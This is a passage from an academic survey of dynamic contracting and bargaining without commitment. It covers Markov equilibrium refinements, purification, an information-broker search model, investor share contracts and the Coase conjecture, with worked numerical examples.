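Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, objected that stationarity assumes more than simple behaviour. He imagined a bargainer whose strategy is always to demand half of the surplus, but who has demanded 60 per cent for seventeen periods in a row. Someone who thought that the bargainer followed a simple plan would expect 60 per cent again, but if strategies are stationary, the other side still expects a demand for half. Rubinstein called this passivity of beliefs, and complained that it removes much of what sequential games are meant to capture, namely how people change their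 behaviour and expectations as they gain experience.

Maskin and Tirole reply that Rubinstein's story is about players who do not know each other's preferences, and that the right concept for such a game is a Markov version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which a player does update his beliefs about the other's type. This answers only part of the objection when just one side has private information. In the durable-good example, the seller learns from the buyer's refusals, but the buyer already knows the seller's cost and has nothing to learn about her. After she has asked a price of 3 seventeen times and he has refused each time, he still expects her to ask 2 next. He would take her persistence seriously only if the model included some uncertainty about her, such as a small chance that she is a type who never cuts her price.

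Authors also value the restriction because it yields sharp predictions, though this convenience is not evidence that people behave this way. The predictions are also not always sharp. Gul and colleagues consider a seller whose cost is zero and buyers whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the players are patient enough, there is a continuum of stationary equilibria, each with its own price path. The published article, *Foundations of dynamic monopoly and the coase conjecture* (1986), reports that at most one of them has analytic strategies, which are smooth in a demanding mathematical sense. A theorist who wants a single prediction needs a further reason to prefer analytic strategies.

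One can combine two stationary equilibria into an equilibrium that is not stationary. Suppose that if the seller opens at the first price of the equilibrium that is better for her, the players continue with that equilibrium, and if she opens at any other price, they continue with the worse one. She will then open at the better equilibrium's first price. The combined equilibrium is not stationary because consumers' later decisions depend on the opening price, even though play after the opening is always consistent with a stationary equilibrium.

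In some games, theorists can prove that equilibria are stationary rather than assume it. Gul and colleagues prove it for a durable good when the lowest value is strictly above the seller's cost and the distribution of values satisfies a mild condition near the bottom. The running example meets both conditions. Trade must then end after finitely many periods, so backward induction can start from the last one. If the lowest value equals the cost, trade can continue forever, and stationarity has to be assumed.

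With many consumers instead of a single buyer, even this proof needs an assumption about which events the players notice. Gul and colleagues change their example so that twice as many consumers value the good at 3 as at 1. In the usual equilibrium, the seller charges 2 and then 1. In another equilibrium, she charges 2.50, some of the consumers who value the good at 3 buy, and she then charges 1. These buyers pay 2.50 because she would charge 2 next if even one of them refused. One person's refusal doesn't change the remaining demand, so she would be reacting to something that doesn't affect her profit. Gul and colleagues rule this out by assuming that players ignore the choices of any group too small to affect demand.

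### Deciding which parts of the past matter

How much a Markov restriction rules out depends on what counts as a state. A theorist who can include anything about past play in the state, such as whether the seller has cut her price before, can make any strategy Markov. Maskin and Tirole therefore derive the states from the payoffs, for games in which everyone sees all past moves.

One way to define a Markov strategy is to sort the possible histories at each date into groups. A sorting is consistent if each player ranks his own plans for the future in the same way after any two histories in a group, provided all the other players treat the histories within each group alike. Putting every history in its own group is always consistent. There is also a single coarsest consistent sorting, with groups as large as possible, and its groups are the states. A strategy is Markov if it prescribes the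 same behaviour after all histories in the same state.

In most economic applications, a simpler test gives the same answer. Let *h* and *h*′ be two histories after which the same actions are available, and let *f* be what the players do from then on. The histories belong to the same state if, for each player *i*, there is a positive number α and a term β such that

$$u_i(h',f)=\alpha\,u_i(h,f)+\beta \quad\text{for every } f,$$

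where β may depend on the other players' current actions but not on anything later. A profit that a firm made last year adds a constant to its total payoff and leaves its ranking of future plans unchanged, so it is not part of the state. A machine that the firm bought last year lowers its future costs and usually is.

Maskin and Tirole themselves note that the definition is fragile, because two histories count as equivalent only if these equations hold exactly. Almost any tiny change in the payoffs leaves no two histories equivalent. Each history is then a separate state, so every strategy is Markov and the restriction rules out nothing.

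Their answer is that minor causes should have minor effects, so a past event with almost no influence on future payoffs should have almost no influence on behaviour. One should therefore look for equilibria of the slightly altered game that are close to the Markov equilibria of the original. They prove that such equilibria exist for almost all games with finitely many periods and actions. The exceptions include a two-move game in which the second player is indifferent between two actions, so that the slightest change in payoffs can completely change what both players do. The theorem makes it reasonable to apply the restriction to games that are only approximately like the model, but it does not show that real people behave this way, since they may react strongly to a minor offence.

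### Small private shocks and short memories

Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, say that principled reasons for the restriction, based on strategic considerations, "are limited", but they supply one. They show that, under certain conditions, non-Markov equilibria disappear once each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways that nobody else can see.

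Their main example is a chain store that faces a new potential entrant in every period. If he enters, the store either accommodates him or fights. The entrant gets 1 if he stays out, 2 if he enters and the store accommodates him, and 0 if it fights. The store gets 1 if he stays out, 0 if it accommodates and −*c* if it fights. Each entrant cares only about his own period and sees only what happened in the period before. The store's owner cares about the whole future and remembers everything. In what follows, *c* = 1 and δ = 0.9.

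The owner would like to deter entry by fighting. Suppose entrants come in only if she accommodated in the previous period. Her best reply is then to fight every time, because one fight costs 1 and keeps later entrants away. But if she always fights, an entrant should stay out even after she has accommodated, so these strategies are not an equilibrium.

Deterrence can still work if the players randomise. Let the owner fight with probability one half whatever has happened before. An entrant then expects ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1 from entering, the same as from staying out, so he is willing to do either. Let entrants stay out unless the store accommodated in the previous period, and in that case enter with probability *q*. If nobody enters, the store is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If somebody does enter, fighting gives the owner −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. To make her indifferent, accommodating must also be worth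 8, which requires

$$q=\frac{c}{\delta(1+c)}=\frac{1}{1.8}\approx 0.56.$$

No one ever enters in this equilibrium. An entrant who has just seen the store accommodate expects the same treatment as one who has not. He behaves differently only because he is indifferent and his equilibrium strategy breaks the tie according to what he has seen.

Now suppose that in every period the entrant gets a small random bonus, of up to ε, for staying out, and the owner gets one for fighting. The bonuses are independent, and each player sees only their own, just before moving. Exact ties then have probability zero, so each player almost always has a single best action.

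When the owner responds to an entrant, the next entrant will see that response but nothing earlier. Her payoffs from fighting and accommodating therefore do not depend on earlier periods, and since she has a single best action, neither does her choice. The current entrant can infer this, so he expects the same chance of a fight whether or not she accommodated his predecessor. He too has a single best action, so he ignores what happened to his predecessor. The owner therefore cannot deter anyone by fighting. Fighting costs her 1 and brings her at most ε, so when ε is small she always accommodates and every entrant comes in. She earns 0 per period instead of 1, however small the bonuses are.

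An equilibrium is purifiable if it is the limit of equilibria of such disturbed games as the disturbances shrink to zero. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that every purifiable PBE is Markov if only one player moves at a time and all players except possibly one have bounded memory. As in the example, a player with a single best action takes an irrelevant past event into account only if someone later will do so too. That later player needs the same justification, and so on. With bounded memory this cannot continue forever, because eventually nobody who could respond knows about the event. Markov equilibria in which players randomise can still be purifiable, because a player who responds to a private bonus appears to an outsider to be randomising.

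The theorem fails if the store and the entrant move at the same time. In an example from Bhaskar and colleagues, the entrant stays out and the store chooses to fight as long as both did so in the previous period. After any other outcome, entrants come in and the store accommodates forever. If the store's owner is patient enough, both players strictly prefer to follow these strategies, so small bonuses don't change their choices. Each player's choice depends on the past because the other's does in the same period, so this dependence doesn't require a chain of later players.

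It also fails if several players have unbounded memory. If every entrant can remember the whole history, the equilibrium in which the store deters entry becomes purifiable. A public record that summarises the distant past, such as whether the store has ever accommodated an entrant, can have the same effect. It can fail even with a short record if the record combines several actions. Bhaskar and colleagues describe a chain of generations in which each person can give up 1 to give the previous person 2, and sees only the total number of gifts made by the last two people. If everyone gives only when that total is 2, giving can continue indefinitely and survives small shocks. Someone who sees a total of 1 cannot tell which of the two failed to give, which can make it optimal for him not to give.

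How much the theorem supports stationarity in contracting therefore depends on who the parties are. A principal who makes an offer and an agent who then responds do move one at a time. Bounded memory may be a fair description if one of them is replaced regularly, as managers and governments are, but two people who deal with each other for years can both remember how the relationship began. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris's 2012 paper extends the argument to long-lived players, including bargainers who take turns making offers, but only if at most one of them uses a strategy that looks back more than a fixed number of periods. This assumes part of what the theorem was supposed to establish. The theorem also requires that players can see the current state and that their private shocks are independent across periods. A buyer whose privately known value for the good stays at 3 from year to year does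 not meet these conditions.

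## Unchanging settings: when the missing commitment costs nothing and when it costs something

When the agent has no private information, the principal learns nothing from his refusals, and finding a stationary equilibrium takes only a little algebra. *Persuaded Search*, the model of the employer and the information broker, is a useful example because the broker loses nothing by being unable to commit.

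The employer (the agent) considers one candidate per period until he fills his vacancy, and his payoff is the quality of the person he hires. He cannot go back to a candidate he has passed over. Neither he nor the broker (the principal) can see a candidate's quality, but both know the distribution it comes from. At the start of each period, the broker offers a test of the current candidate at a price. She can design and run any test at no cost, from one that reveals quality exactly to one that reveals nothing. If the employer buys, both see the result. He then hires the candidate or moves on to the next. The broker does not care whom he hires, and she earns money only while he is searching.

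Mekonnen and colleagues had pre-employment testing in mind, where firms typically pay per test and do not sign long contracts. In every period, a more informative test is worth more to the employer in that period, but it may also show him that the candidate is good enough to hire, and then the broker loses a customer.

### Four conditions

Let *U* be the employer's continuation value at the start of a period and *V* the broker's. Passing over a candidate is then worth δ*U* to the employer today. A test matters to him only through the expected quality *m* that he assigns to the candidate after seeing the result, so one can describe any test by the distribution *G* of *m* that it produces. Define

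$$c_G(w)=\mathbb{E}_G\big[\max(m-w,\,0)\big],$$

the expected gain from being able to hire the candidate when searching on is worth *w*. Write *c*<sub>0</sub>(*w*) for the same gain without a test, when *m* is simply the average quality. A stationary equilibrium consists of a test *G*, a price *p* and the values *U* and *V*, and it has to satisfy four conditions after every history.

1. Stopping rule: the employer hires if *m* is above δ*U* and otherwise searches on.
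2. Participation: he buys a test if its price is at most *c<sub>G</sub>*(δ*U*) − *c*<sub>0</sub>(δ*U*), which is what the test adds to his payoff.
3. Profit maximisation: among all the tests and prices he would accept, the broker's offer maximises *p* + *G*(δ*U*)δ*V*, where *G*(δ*U*) is the probability that he searches on.
4. Self-generating values: the contract must produce the values that the players expect, so *U* = δ*U* + *c<sub>G</sub>*(δ*U*) − *p* and *V* = *p* + *G*(δ*U*)δ*V*.

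The first three conditions rule out profitable one-shot deviations, holding the future fixed, and this includes deviations in the employer's response to offers that the broker never makes in equilibrium. The fourth links the future to the present, since the same contract will be offered again next period.

### Solving for the contract

The participation condition must hold with equality. If the employer strictly preferred to buy, the broker could charge slightly more and the employer would still buy, because in a stationary equilibrium his later treatment does not depend on what he pays now. The price therefore equals the test's full value to the employer, leaving him no better off than if he refused. Putting this price into the equation for *U* gives *U* = δ*U* + *c*<sub>0</sub>(δ*U*), which is the equation for an employer who never sees a test. Such an employer hires the first candidate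 he meets, so *U* is the average quality.

Now suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and δ is 0.9. The employer's value is 0.5, so passing over a candidate is worth 0.45 to him.

The employer responds to any test result by either hiring or not hiring, so the broker can merge all the results that make him hire into a "pass" and all the others into a "fail" without changing what he does or what he will pay. For any given probability of a fail, the test is worth most to him if the candidates who fail are the worst ones. The broker therefore needs to consider only pass/fail tests with a pass mark *x*.

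Without a test, the employer would hire the candidate. The test saves him from hiring those who fail, who make up a fraction *x* of all candidates and have an average quality of *x*/2. He gets 0.45 by searching on instead, so he will pay

$$p(x)=x\left(0.45-\frac{x}{2}\right).$$

The broker also keeps her customer with probability *x*, which is worth 0.9*V* to her. She maximises *p*(*x*) + 0.9*Vx*, and the best pass mark is

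$$x=0.45+0.9V.$$

The right-hand side is the value of continued search to the two of them together, 0.45 to the employer and 0.9*V* to the broker. She fails a candidate exactly when that sum exceeds the candidate's quality. This rule is socially efficient even though she is only trying to maximise her own profit. She charges the employer the full value of the test to him, so she takes his gains and losses into account.

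With this pass mark, the equation for *V* reduces to *V* = *x*²/2. Solving the two equations gives *x* ≈ 0.627 and *V* ≈ 0.196, and the price of a test is about 0.086. An employer who could see every candidate's quality for free would also hire anyone above 0.627, and his search would be worth 0.696. That is 0.196 more than the 0.5 he gets without information, and the broker collects the whole difference.

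| Pass mark | Price per test | Tests bought, on average | Broker's value if she sells this test every period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.101 | 1.8 | 0.170 |
| 0.627 | 0.086 | 2.7 | 0.196 |
| 0.8 | 0.040 | 5 | 0.143 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A pass mark of 0.45 suits the employer best, given what he expects from further search, so he pays most for that test. But he stops searching sooner than the broker wants. A pass mark of 0.9 keeps him searching for ten periods on average, but the test is worthless to him, because candidates who fail have an average quality of 0.45 and he is equally well off hiring them or searching further.

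The equilibrium test works only because it is coarse. A candidate of quality 0.55 ought to fail, since continued search is worth 0.627 to the two players together. But an employer who knew the quality was 0.55 would hire, because he expects only 0.45 from searching on. The broker prevents this by giving the candidate the same "fail" as much worse ones. The average quality of those who fail is 0.313, so the employer keeps searching. The broker can reveal more about the candidates who pass without changing the price or the length of the search. Mekonnen and colleagues cite Autor and Scarborough's study of a real testing firm, whose tests produced detailed scores but which grouped the low scorers together. Employers hired 0.08 per cent of that group.

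For any smooth distribution *F* of quality, Mekonnen and colleagues prove that every stationary equilibrium gives the players the same payoffs. Write *u*<sub>full</sub> and *u*<sub>none</sub> for the value of search with free, perfect information and with none. The broker gets *u*<sub>full</sub> − *u*<sub>none</sub>, the employer gets *u*<sub>none</sub>, and the price per test is

$$p=(u_{\text{full}}-u_{\text{none}})\,(1-\delta F(\bar r)),\qquad \bar r=\delta u_{\text{full}}.$$

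The only requirement is that the lowest possible quality is below δ times the average. Otherwise the employer would take the first candidate whatever a test revealed, so information would have no value. As δ approaches 1, the search gets longer and the price of each test falls towards zero, so the broker collects her profit in many tiny payments.

### The same profit in one payment

A broker with full commitment could collect the employer's whole gain from testing on the first day by, in effect, selling him the testing technology. She would charge 0.196 and promise to test every later candidate for free, with a test that reveals quality exactly. If he refused, she would never sell him anything again. He would then choose between 0.5 on his own and 0.696 − 0.196 = 0.5 with her help, so he would be just willing to accept.

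No contract can earn her more, because the two players together can get at most 0.696 and the employer can always secure 0.5 by hiring the first candidate.

Under spot contracts, neither the promise nor the threat is credible. Once the broker has the fee, she would rather charge for the second test than give it away. She would also rather sell to an employer who refused yesterday than lose him as a customer. He therefore expects a continuation value of 0.5, whatever he pays today. Even a test that reveals the current candidate's quality exactly is worth only 0.101 to him, so he turns down a fee of 0.196.

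The broker still gets the same 0.196, but in instalments. Commitment would have let her charge in advance, but she doesn't need to if she can charge in full for each test as she delivers it. Commitment would also have made the employer search for longer, because he would have looked forward to free tests. She instead keeps him searching by withholding information about the current candidate.

The seller in the two-period example, by contrast, lost 0.075 of the 1.5 she could have earned with commitment. *The (No) Value of Commitment* (Hancart, 2025) gives a general condition under which a principal loses nothing in one-shot problems, where she chooses a mechanism and an agent responds. Commitment has no value to the principal if, after a slight change in any direction to the best mechanism she could commit to, the agent always still has an optimal response that would have given her the maximum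 payoff under the original mechanism. When the agent has finitely many possible actions, it is enough that the payoff the principal can achieve doesn't jump at the best mechanism.

In the sale to a buyer worth 3 or 1, the seller's revenue does jump. Suppose the opening price is 3 and the seller commits to a probability of cutting the price to 1 after a refusal. If the probability is zero, the high type is willing to buy at once and she earns 1.5. If it is even slightly positive, he strictly prefers to wait, and her revenue drops to about 1.35. Her best plan requires the high type to buy when he is indifferent between buying and refusing, and he is indifferent only if he is certain that she will not cut the price. Hancart's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a jump does not prove that commitment is valuable, though commitment is valuable in this example.

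### What the broker's result depends on

The broker's game repeats, so a theorem about one-shot problems does not explain her success. She succeeds partly because nobody has lasting private information. If an employer privately knew that good staff were unusually valuable to him, he would reveal this by paying a high price, and the broker could then charge him more for the rest of the search. Mekonnen and colleagues also leave open the case in which the employer has private information about each candidate, because the broker would then have to guess how much a test is worth to him.

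The result also depends on the assumption that the employer ignores history when deciding whether to buy, which prevents him from holding out for better terms. If his decision can depend on the past, the same game has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which the broker earns nothing. In this equilibrium, she offers fully revealing tests for free in every period, so his search is worth 0.696. If she offers anything else, he refuses it, and free tests resume in the next period. If he accepts it instead, the players switch to the stationary equilibrium, in which his search is worth only 0.5.

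If the broker deviates by asking for money, the employer can get 0.9 × 0.696 = 0.627 by refusing and continuing to search. Accepting gives him at most 0.601, even before he pays, because he will face the usual price from then on. He therefore refuses, and the broker gains nothing by asking. With commitment she would have earned 0.196. The finding that commitment is worthless to her therefore holds for stationary equilibria but not for every PBE of the game. Here, the restriction to stationary strategies favours the principal.

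The third requirement is that the employer has no free source of information. Suppose both players can see something about the candidate before they deal, such as a degree or work history. Mekonnen and colleagues show that the employer then gets exactly what he could have earned from this public information alone. The broker gets the rest of the 0.696, minus any waste.

Sometimes the search stays efficient even though the broker's profit falls sharply. If the public information reveals whether a candidate's quality is above or below 0.5, the employer can earn 0.682 without the broker by hiring the first candidate in the upper half. The broker can add only 0.015, and she does so by testing candidates in the upper half with the efficient pass mark.

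Suppose instead that the public information identifies candidates with qualities between 0.5 and 0.6 and reveals nothing about the others. An employer on his own gains nothing from this. He still hires the first candidate, because everyone he meets has an expected quality above 0.45, and his value remains 0.5. But when he meets a candidate from the identified group, he knows the quality is at least 0.5, so no test result can make him give up the candidate for a search worth 0.45 to him. Efficiency requires him to keep searching, since the candidate's quality is at most 0.6, which is less than 0.627. The broker's value falls from 0.196 to 0.182, with no offsetting gain to anyone else.

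Here commitment would benefit the broker. If she could promise the employer free tests in the future, he would be willing to pass over a mediocre candidate, and she could charge him for that promise, so she would still earn 0.196 on average. Without commitment, she relied on hiding mediocre candidates among bad ones, which the public information now prevents.

The broker may also have too few bad candidates to group with better ones. Suppose the public information identifies candidates whose qualities are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.7, and continuing to search is again worth 0.45 to the employer. He will pass over those who fail only if their average quality is at most 0.45, so the pass mark can be no higher than 0.5. At that mark he is indifferent about hiring a candidate who fails, so the test is worth nothing to him. The broker still provides it for free because it gives her a one-in-three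 chance of keeping her customer. Mekonnen and colleagues describe such beliefs as having a thin left tail. In their model, inefficiency arises only from these beliefs and from beliefs that are too optimistic, as in the previous example.

Free information therefore never makes the employer worse off when he starts searching, but it can shorten his search and leave him with a worse hire. Mekonnen and colleagues connect this to Hoffman, Kahn and Li's finding that firms that screen résumés as well as test candidates hire less productive workers than firms that rely on tests alone. Hoffman, Kahn and Li attributed the difference to error or bias among hiring managers. In the model, fully rational managers could produce the same pattern, but this does not establish which explanation is right.

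Other changes to the model have less effect on the broker's ability to extract the gains, though some affect how long the search lasts. If the employer pays only when he hires, as clients of estate agents do, the broker still captures the full surplus, but she now wants to persuade him to stop searching. The search lasts too long if she is more patient than he is and ends too soon if she is less patient.

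### The same share every period, and a better plan

In the broker's case, the contract was unchanging and the power to commit was worthless. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) gives an example in which a principal without commitment offers the same terms every period but would still benefit from being able to commit.

An investor (the principal) backs an entrepreneur (the agent) who is trying to solve a problem with many possible approaches, only some of which can work. At each moment, the entrepreneur divides a fixed amount of effort between opening new approaches and going deeper into those he already has. He wants to work, so the investor needn't worry about idleness. But every new approach takes creative effort on his part that she neither sees nor pays for. She sees only whether he has succeeded. A success is worth 1 in total, and she offers him a share of it. The model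 assumes he cannot pay her up front, because otherwise he could buy the project and solve the problem efficiently.

The entrepreneur bears the whole cost of new approaches but receives only part of the reward, so he opens too few of them and spends too long on each. A larger share of the reward makes him search more broadly but leaves less for the investor.

Suppose first that both know how difficult the problem is. Let *r* be the rate at which they discount the future, *c* the cost of a new approach, ν the rate at which new approaches turn out to be valid, and λ the rate at which effort on a valid approach produces success. Let *d* be the depth of the search, meaning the effort spent so far per approach. If the entrepreneur opens new approaches just fast enough to keep *d* constant, success arrives at the constant rate

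$$\frac{\nu\,(1-e^{-\lambda d})}{d}.$$

The prospects look the same however long the entrepreneur has failed. Wu shows that without commitment there is a Markov equilibrium in which the investor offers the same share at every moment and the entrepreneur keeps the depth constant. With Wu's illustrative values (*r* = 1, *c* = 0.5, ν = 0.85 and λ = 1), the share is about 0.66 and the depth about 4. An entrepreneur who received the full value of success would choose a depth of only 2.2.

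An investor who can commit prefers a share that falls over time. With the same numbers it starts at about 0.67, just above the constant share, and declines towards *c*/ν, or 0.59, which is the lowest share at which opening new approaches could ever be worthwhile for the entrepreneur. The advantage comes from the effect of later shares on earlier choices. Let *I*(*t*) be the constant share that would lead him to search as broadly by time *t* as he does under the contract. The contract α(*t*) must then satisfy

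$$\alpha(t)-\frac{\dot\alpha(t)}{r}=I(t).$$

If the share is falling, the second term on the left is positive, so the investor can induce a given breadth of search with a smaller share than a constant contract would require. At the start, she offers a share of 0.666 and gets the breadth of search that a constant share of 0.674 would induce. The entrepreneur tries more approaches to succeed sooner, because a success will be worth less to him later.

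She cannot do this with spot contracts because of Kydland and Prescott's problem. When the late date arrives, she would rather raise the share to keep the entrepreneur opening new approaches. He foresees this, so he feels no time pressure.

The broker avoids the problem because nothing carries over between her periods. A candidate the employer passed over last week doesn't affect the value of this week's test. A new approach, by contrast, raises the chance of success for as long as the entrepreneur has it, and only he knows how many he has opened. Wu relates this to a condition from Fudenberg, Holmström and Milgrom's 1990 study of when short-term contracts can replace a long-term one. The condition requires both parties to have the same knowledge of what the technology can produce in the future. The entrepreneur's hidden choices violate it, even though he began with no private information.

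With the numbers above, commitment raises the investor's profit by well under 1 per cent, because most of the discounted profit comes from early dates, when the two contracts are nearly the same. Behaviour differs much more in the long run, as the number of approaches tried under the falling share eventually becomes negligible compared with the number tried under the constant share. Wu's solution covers only contracts under which the entrepreneur always divides his effort between new and existing approaches, so it does not rule out that a contract with a deadline would do better still.

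If the difficulty of the problem is unknown, the committed investor also has a reason to raise the entrepreneur's share over time. Both parties become more pessimistic as failures accumulate, so she may have to offer him more to keep him exploring. Wu isolates this effect in a variant with a single approach that is known to be valid, where the entrepreneur chooses only how hard to work. Under the best contract with commitment, his share then never falls while he is working. When this effect is combined with the one that lowers the share, the share may fall, rise and fall again.

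### Other models of hidden effort

Falling rewards also appear when the agent only chooses how hard to work. Mason and Välimäki (2011), in *Dynamic Moral Hazard and Stopping*, study a principal who wants an agent to complete a project but cannot see the agent's effort, which affects the probability of completion in each period. With full commitment, the agent's wage and continuation value both decline over time, which gives him more reason to finish sooner.

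Hidden effort can also create private information where none existed. In *Dynamic Moral Hazard, Learning and Belief Manipulation* (2012), the principal and agent are equally unsure at first how difficult a job is, and both learn from the results. If the agent secretly shirks, a poor result makes the principal think the job is harder than she thought, while the agent knows his shirking may be the cause. This gap between their beliefs always benefits him, so the principal has to offer stronger incentives to stop him from creating it. But stronger incentives in the future make it more tempting to shirk today. The problem therefore gets worse the longer the relationship is due to last, and the incentives needed at the start depend on how many periods remain, even though the job never changes.

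Hörner and Samuelson (2015), in *Dynamic Moral Hazard without Commitment*, distinguish between a principal's inability to commit to future payments and her inability to commit to the future scale of a project. In their model, she finances a project in every period, choosing its scale and a plan for paying the agent, who can secretly keep the returns if the project succeeds.

The loss of the first power matters little if the players are patient. The game has equilibria with very low payoffs, and the threat of moving to one of them can keep both players to a plan almost as firmly as a binding contract would, provided their strategies depend on history. The freedom to change the scale has a larger effect. Even if the players start in the equilibrium the principal likes best, the contract eventually settles into repeating the one-period equilibrium, in which she runs the project at full scale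 and pays the agent only on the spot.

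## Selling once to a buyer with a private value: the Coase conjecture

A buyer who turns down a durable good may reveal how much he values it, whereas an employer who turns down the broker's test reveals nothing about himself. When the seller had two chances to sell to a buyer who values the good at 3 or 1, she earned 1.425, only slightly less than the 1.5 she would have earned with full commitment. If there is no last period, so that she can always make another offer after a refusal, her revenue falls to 1.05 when δ is 0.9 and to 1.005 when δ is 0.99.

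### Why keener buyers buy earlier

Suppose a buyer with value *v* is willing to accept today's price *p*, and consider a buyer with a higher value *v*′. If the keener buyer refused, he would follow some plan for accepting later offers. Let *D* be the discounted probability that this plan gets him the good, and *M* the discounted amount he expects to pay. The less keen buyer could follow the same plan but prefers to buy now, so *v* − *p* is at least *Dv* − *M*. Adding *v*′ − *v* to both sides gives

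$$v'-p\;\ge\;(Dv'-M)+(1-D)(v'-v).$$

Any later purchase comes at least one period from now, so *D* is at most δ and the last term is positive. The keener buyer therefore strictly prefers to buy today.

Bargaining theorists call this the skimming property. It means that the seller's belief is always her original one with the highest values removed. To describe this belief with a single number, we can rank the buyers she might be facing from highest value to lowest, giving each a rank *q* between 0 and 1. Let *v*(*q*) be the value of the buyer with rank *q*. In the running example, *v*(*q*) is 3 for ranks up to ½ and 1 for the rest.

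If buyers with ranks up to *Q* would have accepted an earlier offer, the seller learns from a refusal that the buyer's rank is above *Q*. This *Q* is the state of the game. If *Q* = ¼, half of the high types would already have accepted, and the seller believes she faces a high type with probability ¼ ÷ ¾ = 1/3. Ranks also replace the buyer's coin tosses, because two buyers who both value the good at 3 can have different ranks and accept different prices.

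### The seller's problem and the buyer's

Let *P*(*q*) be the limit of the buyer with rank *q*, the highest price he will accept in a stationary equilibrium. Ausubel and colleagues describe the equilibrium with two equations. The seller's is

$$V(Q)=\max_{Q'\ge Q}\;\big[\,P(Q')\,(Q'-Q)+\delta V(Q')\,\big].$$

The seller chooses a rank *Q*′ and charges *P*(*Q*′), which every remaining rank up to *Q*′ accepts. The probability that the buyer's rank lies between *Q* and *Q*′ is *Q*′ − *Q*, so the first term is her expected revenue from today's offer. The second term is what she expects from the remaining ranks, one period later. All these probabilities are measured from the start of the game, so her expected payoff once she has reached state *Q* is *V*(*Q*)/(1 − *Q*).

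Let *t*(*Q*) be the *Q*′ that she chooses. The buyer's equation is then

$$P(Q)=(1-\delta)\,v(Q)+\delta P(t(Q)).$$

The equation describes the lowest-value buyer who accepts today. He can pay *P*(*Q*) now or wait for the next price, *P*(*t*(*Q*)), and he is indifferent if *v*(*Q*) − *P*(*Q*) = δ[*v*(*Q*) − *P*(*t*(*Q*))]. Rearranging this gives the equation. The most he will pay today is the discounted price he expects tomorrow plus (1 − δ)*v*(*Q*), the value to him of having the good one period earlier.

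The equations have to be solved together. *P* looks like an ordinary demand curve to the seller, but its height depends on how quickly buyers expect her to cut the price, and how quickly she wants to cut it depends on *P*.

### The running example without a last period

Because the game has no last period, we need to find a belief at which the seller stops trying to charge the high type more, and then work backward from that belief.

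The seller never charges less than 1. *Bargaining with Binary Private Information* (Dilmé, 2024) gives a short proof for a buyer with two possible values. If the lowest price she ever charged were below 1, both types of buyer would rather pay slightly more today than wait a period for that price, so she could raise it a little and still be sure to sell. Buyers therefore accept any price below 1, and the seller can always secure 1, or as close to it as she likes.

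She also cannot earn more than she would with full commitment, which is the larger of 1 and 3μ, where μ is the probability she assigns to the high type. When μ is below 1/3, both bounds equal 1, so she charges 1 and the game ends.

Let δ be 0.9. If enough high types buy today to bring the seller's belief below 1/3, her next price is 1, and high types will pay up to 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 today. If fewer buy, her next price is 1.2, and those who buy today will pay up to 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.38. No buyer accepts a price above 1.38, however high the seller's opening price.

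| Opening price | Who accepts | Later prices | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both types | none | 1 |
| 1.2 | the high type | 1 | 1.05 |
| 1.38 | the high type with probability ½ | 1.2, then 1 | 1.02 |
| above 1.38 | nobody | 1.2, then 1 | 0.945 |

When δ = 0.9, the seller opens at 1.2 and cuts the price to 1 after a refusal. For any δ, she opens at 3 − 2δ and earns ½(3 − 2δ) + ½δ = 1.5 − ½δ. In the two-period game, she rejected this revealing plan because she could earn more by charging 3 twice.

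Much of what she loses now goes to the buyer. The high type gains 2δ, so the buyer's expected gain is δ.

| | Seller | Buyer | Lost through delay or no sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two chances to sell, δ = 0.9 | 1.425 | 0 | 0.575 |
| No last period, δ = 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| No last period, δ = 0.99 | 1.005 | 0.99 | 0.005 |

Losing the ability to commit therefore hurts the seller but increases the combined surplus, because the low type now gets the good after one period instead of never. In the two-period game, losing the ability to commit reduced the combined surplus.

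### Why a last period helps the seller

In the two-period game, the high type was willing to pay 3 in the first period because the seller, with no later offer to make, would charge 3 again in the second. Without a last period, the high type refuses 3 because he knows a lower price will follow.

A deadline helps the seller only if it is close enough. Dilmé shows how to calculate the equilibrium for any number of periods. In the running example with δ = 0.9, if the seller has up to six periods, she charges 3 in every one. She earns 1.425 with two periods, 1.345 with three, 1.26 with four, 1.17 with five and 1.07 with six. With seven or more, she opens at 1.2, cuts the price to 1 and earns 1.05, as she would with no deadline.

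To keep charging 3, the seller has to remain optimistic enough after each refusal that she would rather wait for the deadline than cut the price. The further away the deadline is, the more optimistic she has to be. With seven chances to sell, she would need to start with a probability of at least 0.52 that the buyer is the high type, but she starts with 0.5.

What matters is the time left, not the number of offers. As the periods become very short, Dilmé finds that the belief needed to sustain the high price approaches

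$$1-\left(1-\frac{\ell}{h}\right)e^{-r\tau\,\ell/(h-\ell)},$$

where *h* and ℓ are the high and low values, *r* is the seller's discount rate and τ is the time until the deadline. For values of 3 and 1 and a starting belief of ½, she can hold the price at 3 if a payment at the deadline is worth more than about 56 per cent of the same payment today. Some high types buy immediately, others buy at a steady rate, and another group buys at the deadline, all at a price of 3. If a payment at the deadline is worth 90 per cent of one today, the seller earns about 1.42, although she could cut her price at any moment.

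### Why frequent offers bring the price down

Gul and colleagues imagine the owner of a mineral spring who can pump water at no cost and change the price at will. Customers who know that she will cut the price to its lowest level within a few minutes can wait for it. Before the first proofs, though, one could have argued that quick price changes would help a monopolist like her by letting her move down the demand curve and charge each customer almost exactly what the water is worth to him.

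If buyers' limits were fixed, a seller with a δ close to 1 would lose little by making many small price cuts, and could charge almost every buyer his limit. But a δ close to 1 also makes buyers more willing to wait, which pushes all their limits towards the lowest value. The second effect is stronger because the number of price cuts stays bounded even as the periods become very short.

The last cut in the running example shows why. Suppose the seller believes that she faces the high type with probability μ, and she can either charge 1 now or charge 3 − 2δ now and 1 next period. The second plan earns her an extra 2(1 − δ) from the high type, but she has to wait a period for the low type's 1. It is better if

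$$2(1-\delta)\,\mu>(1-\delta)(1-\mu).$$

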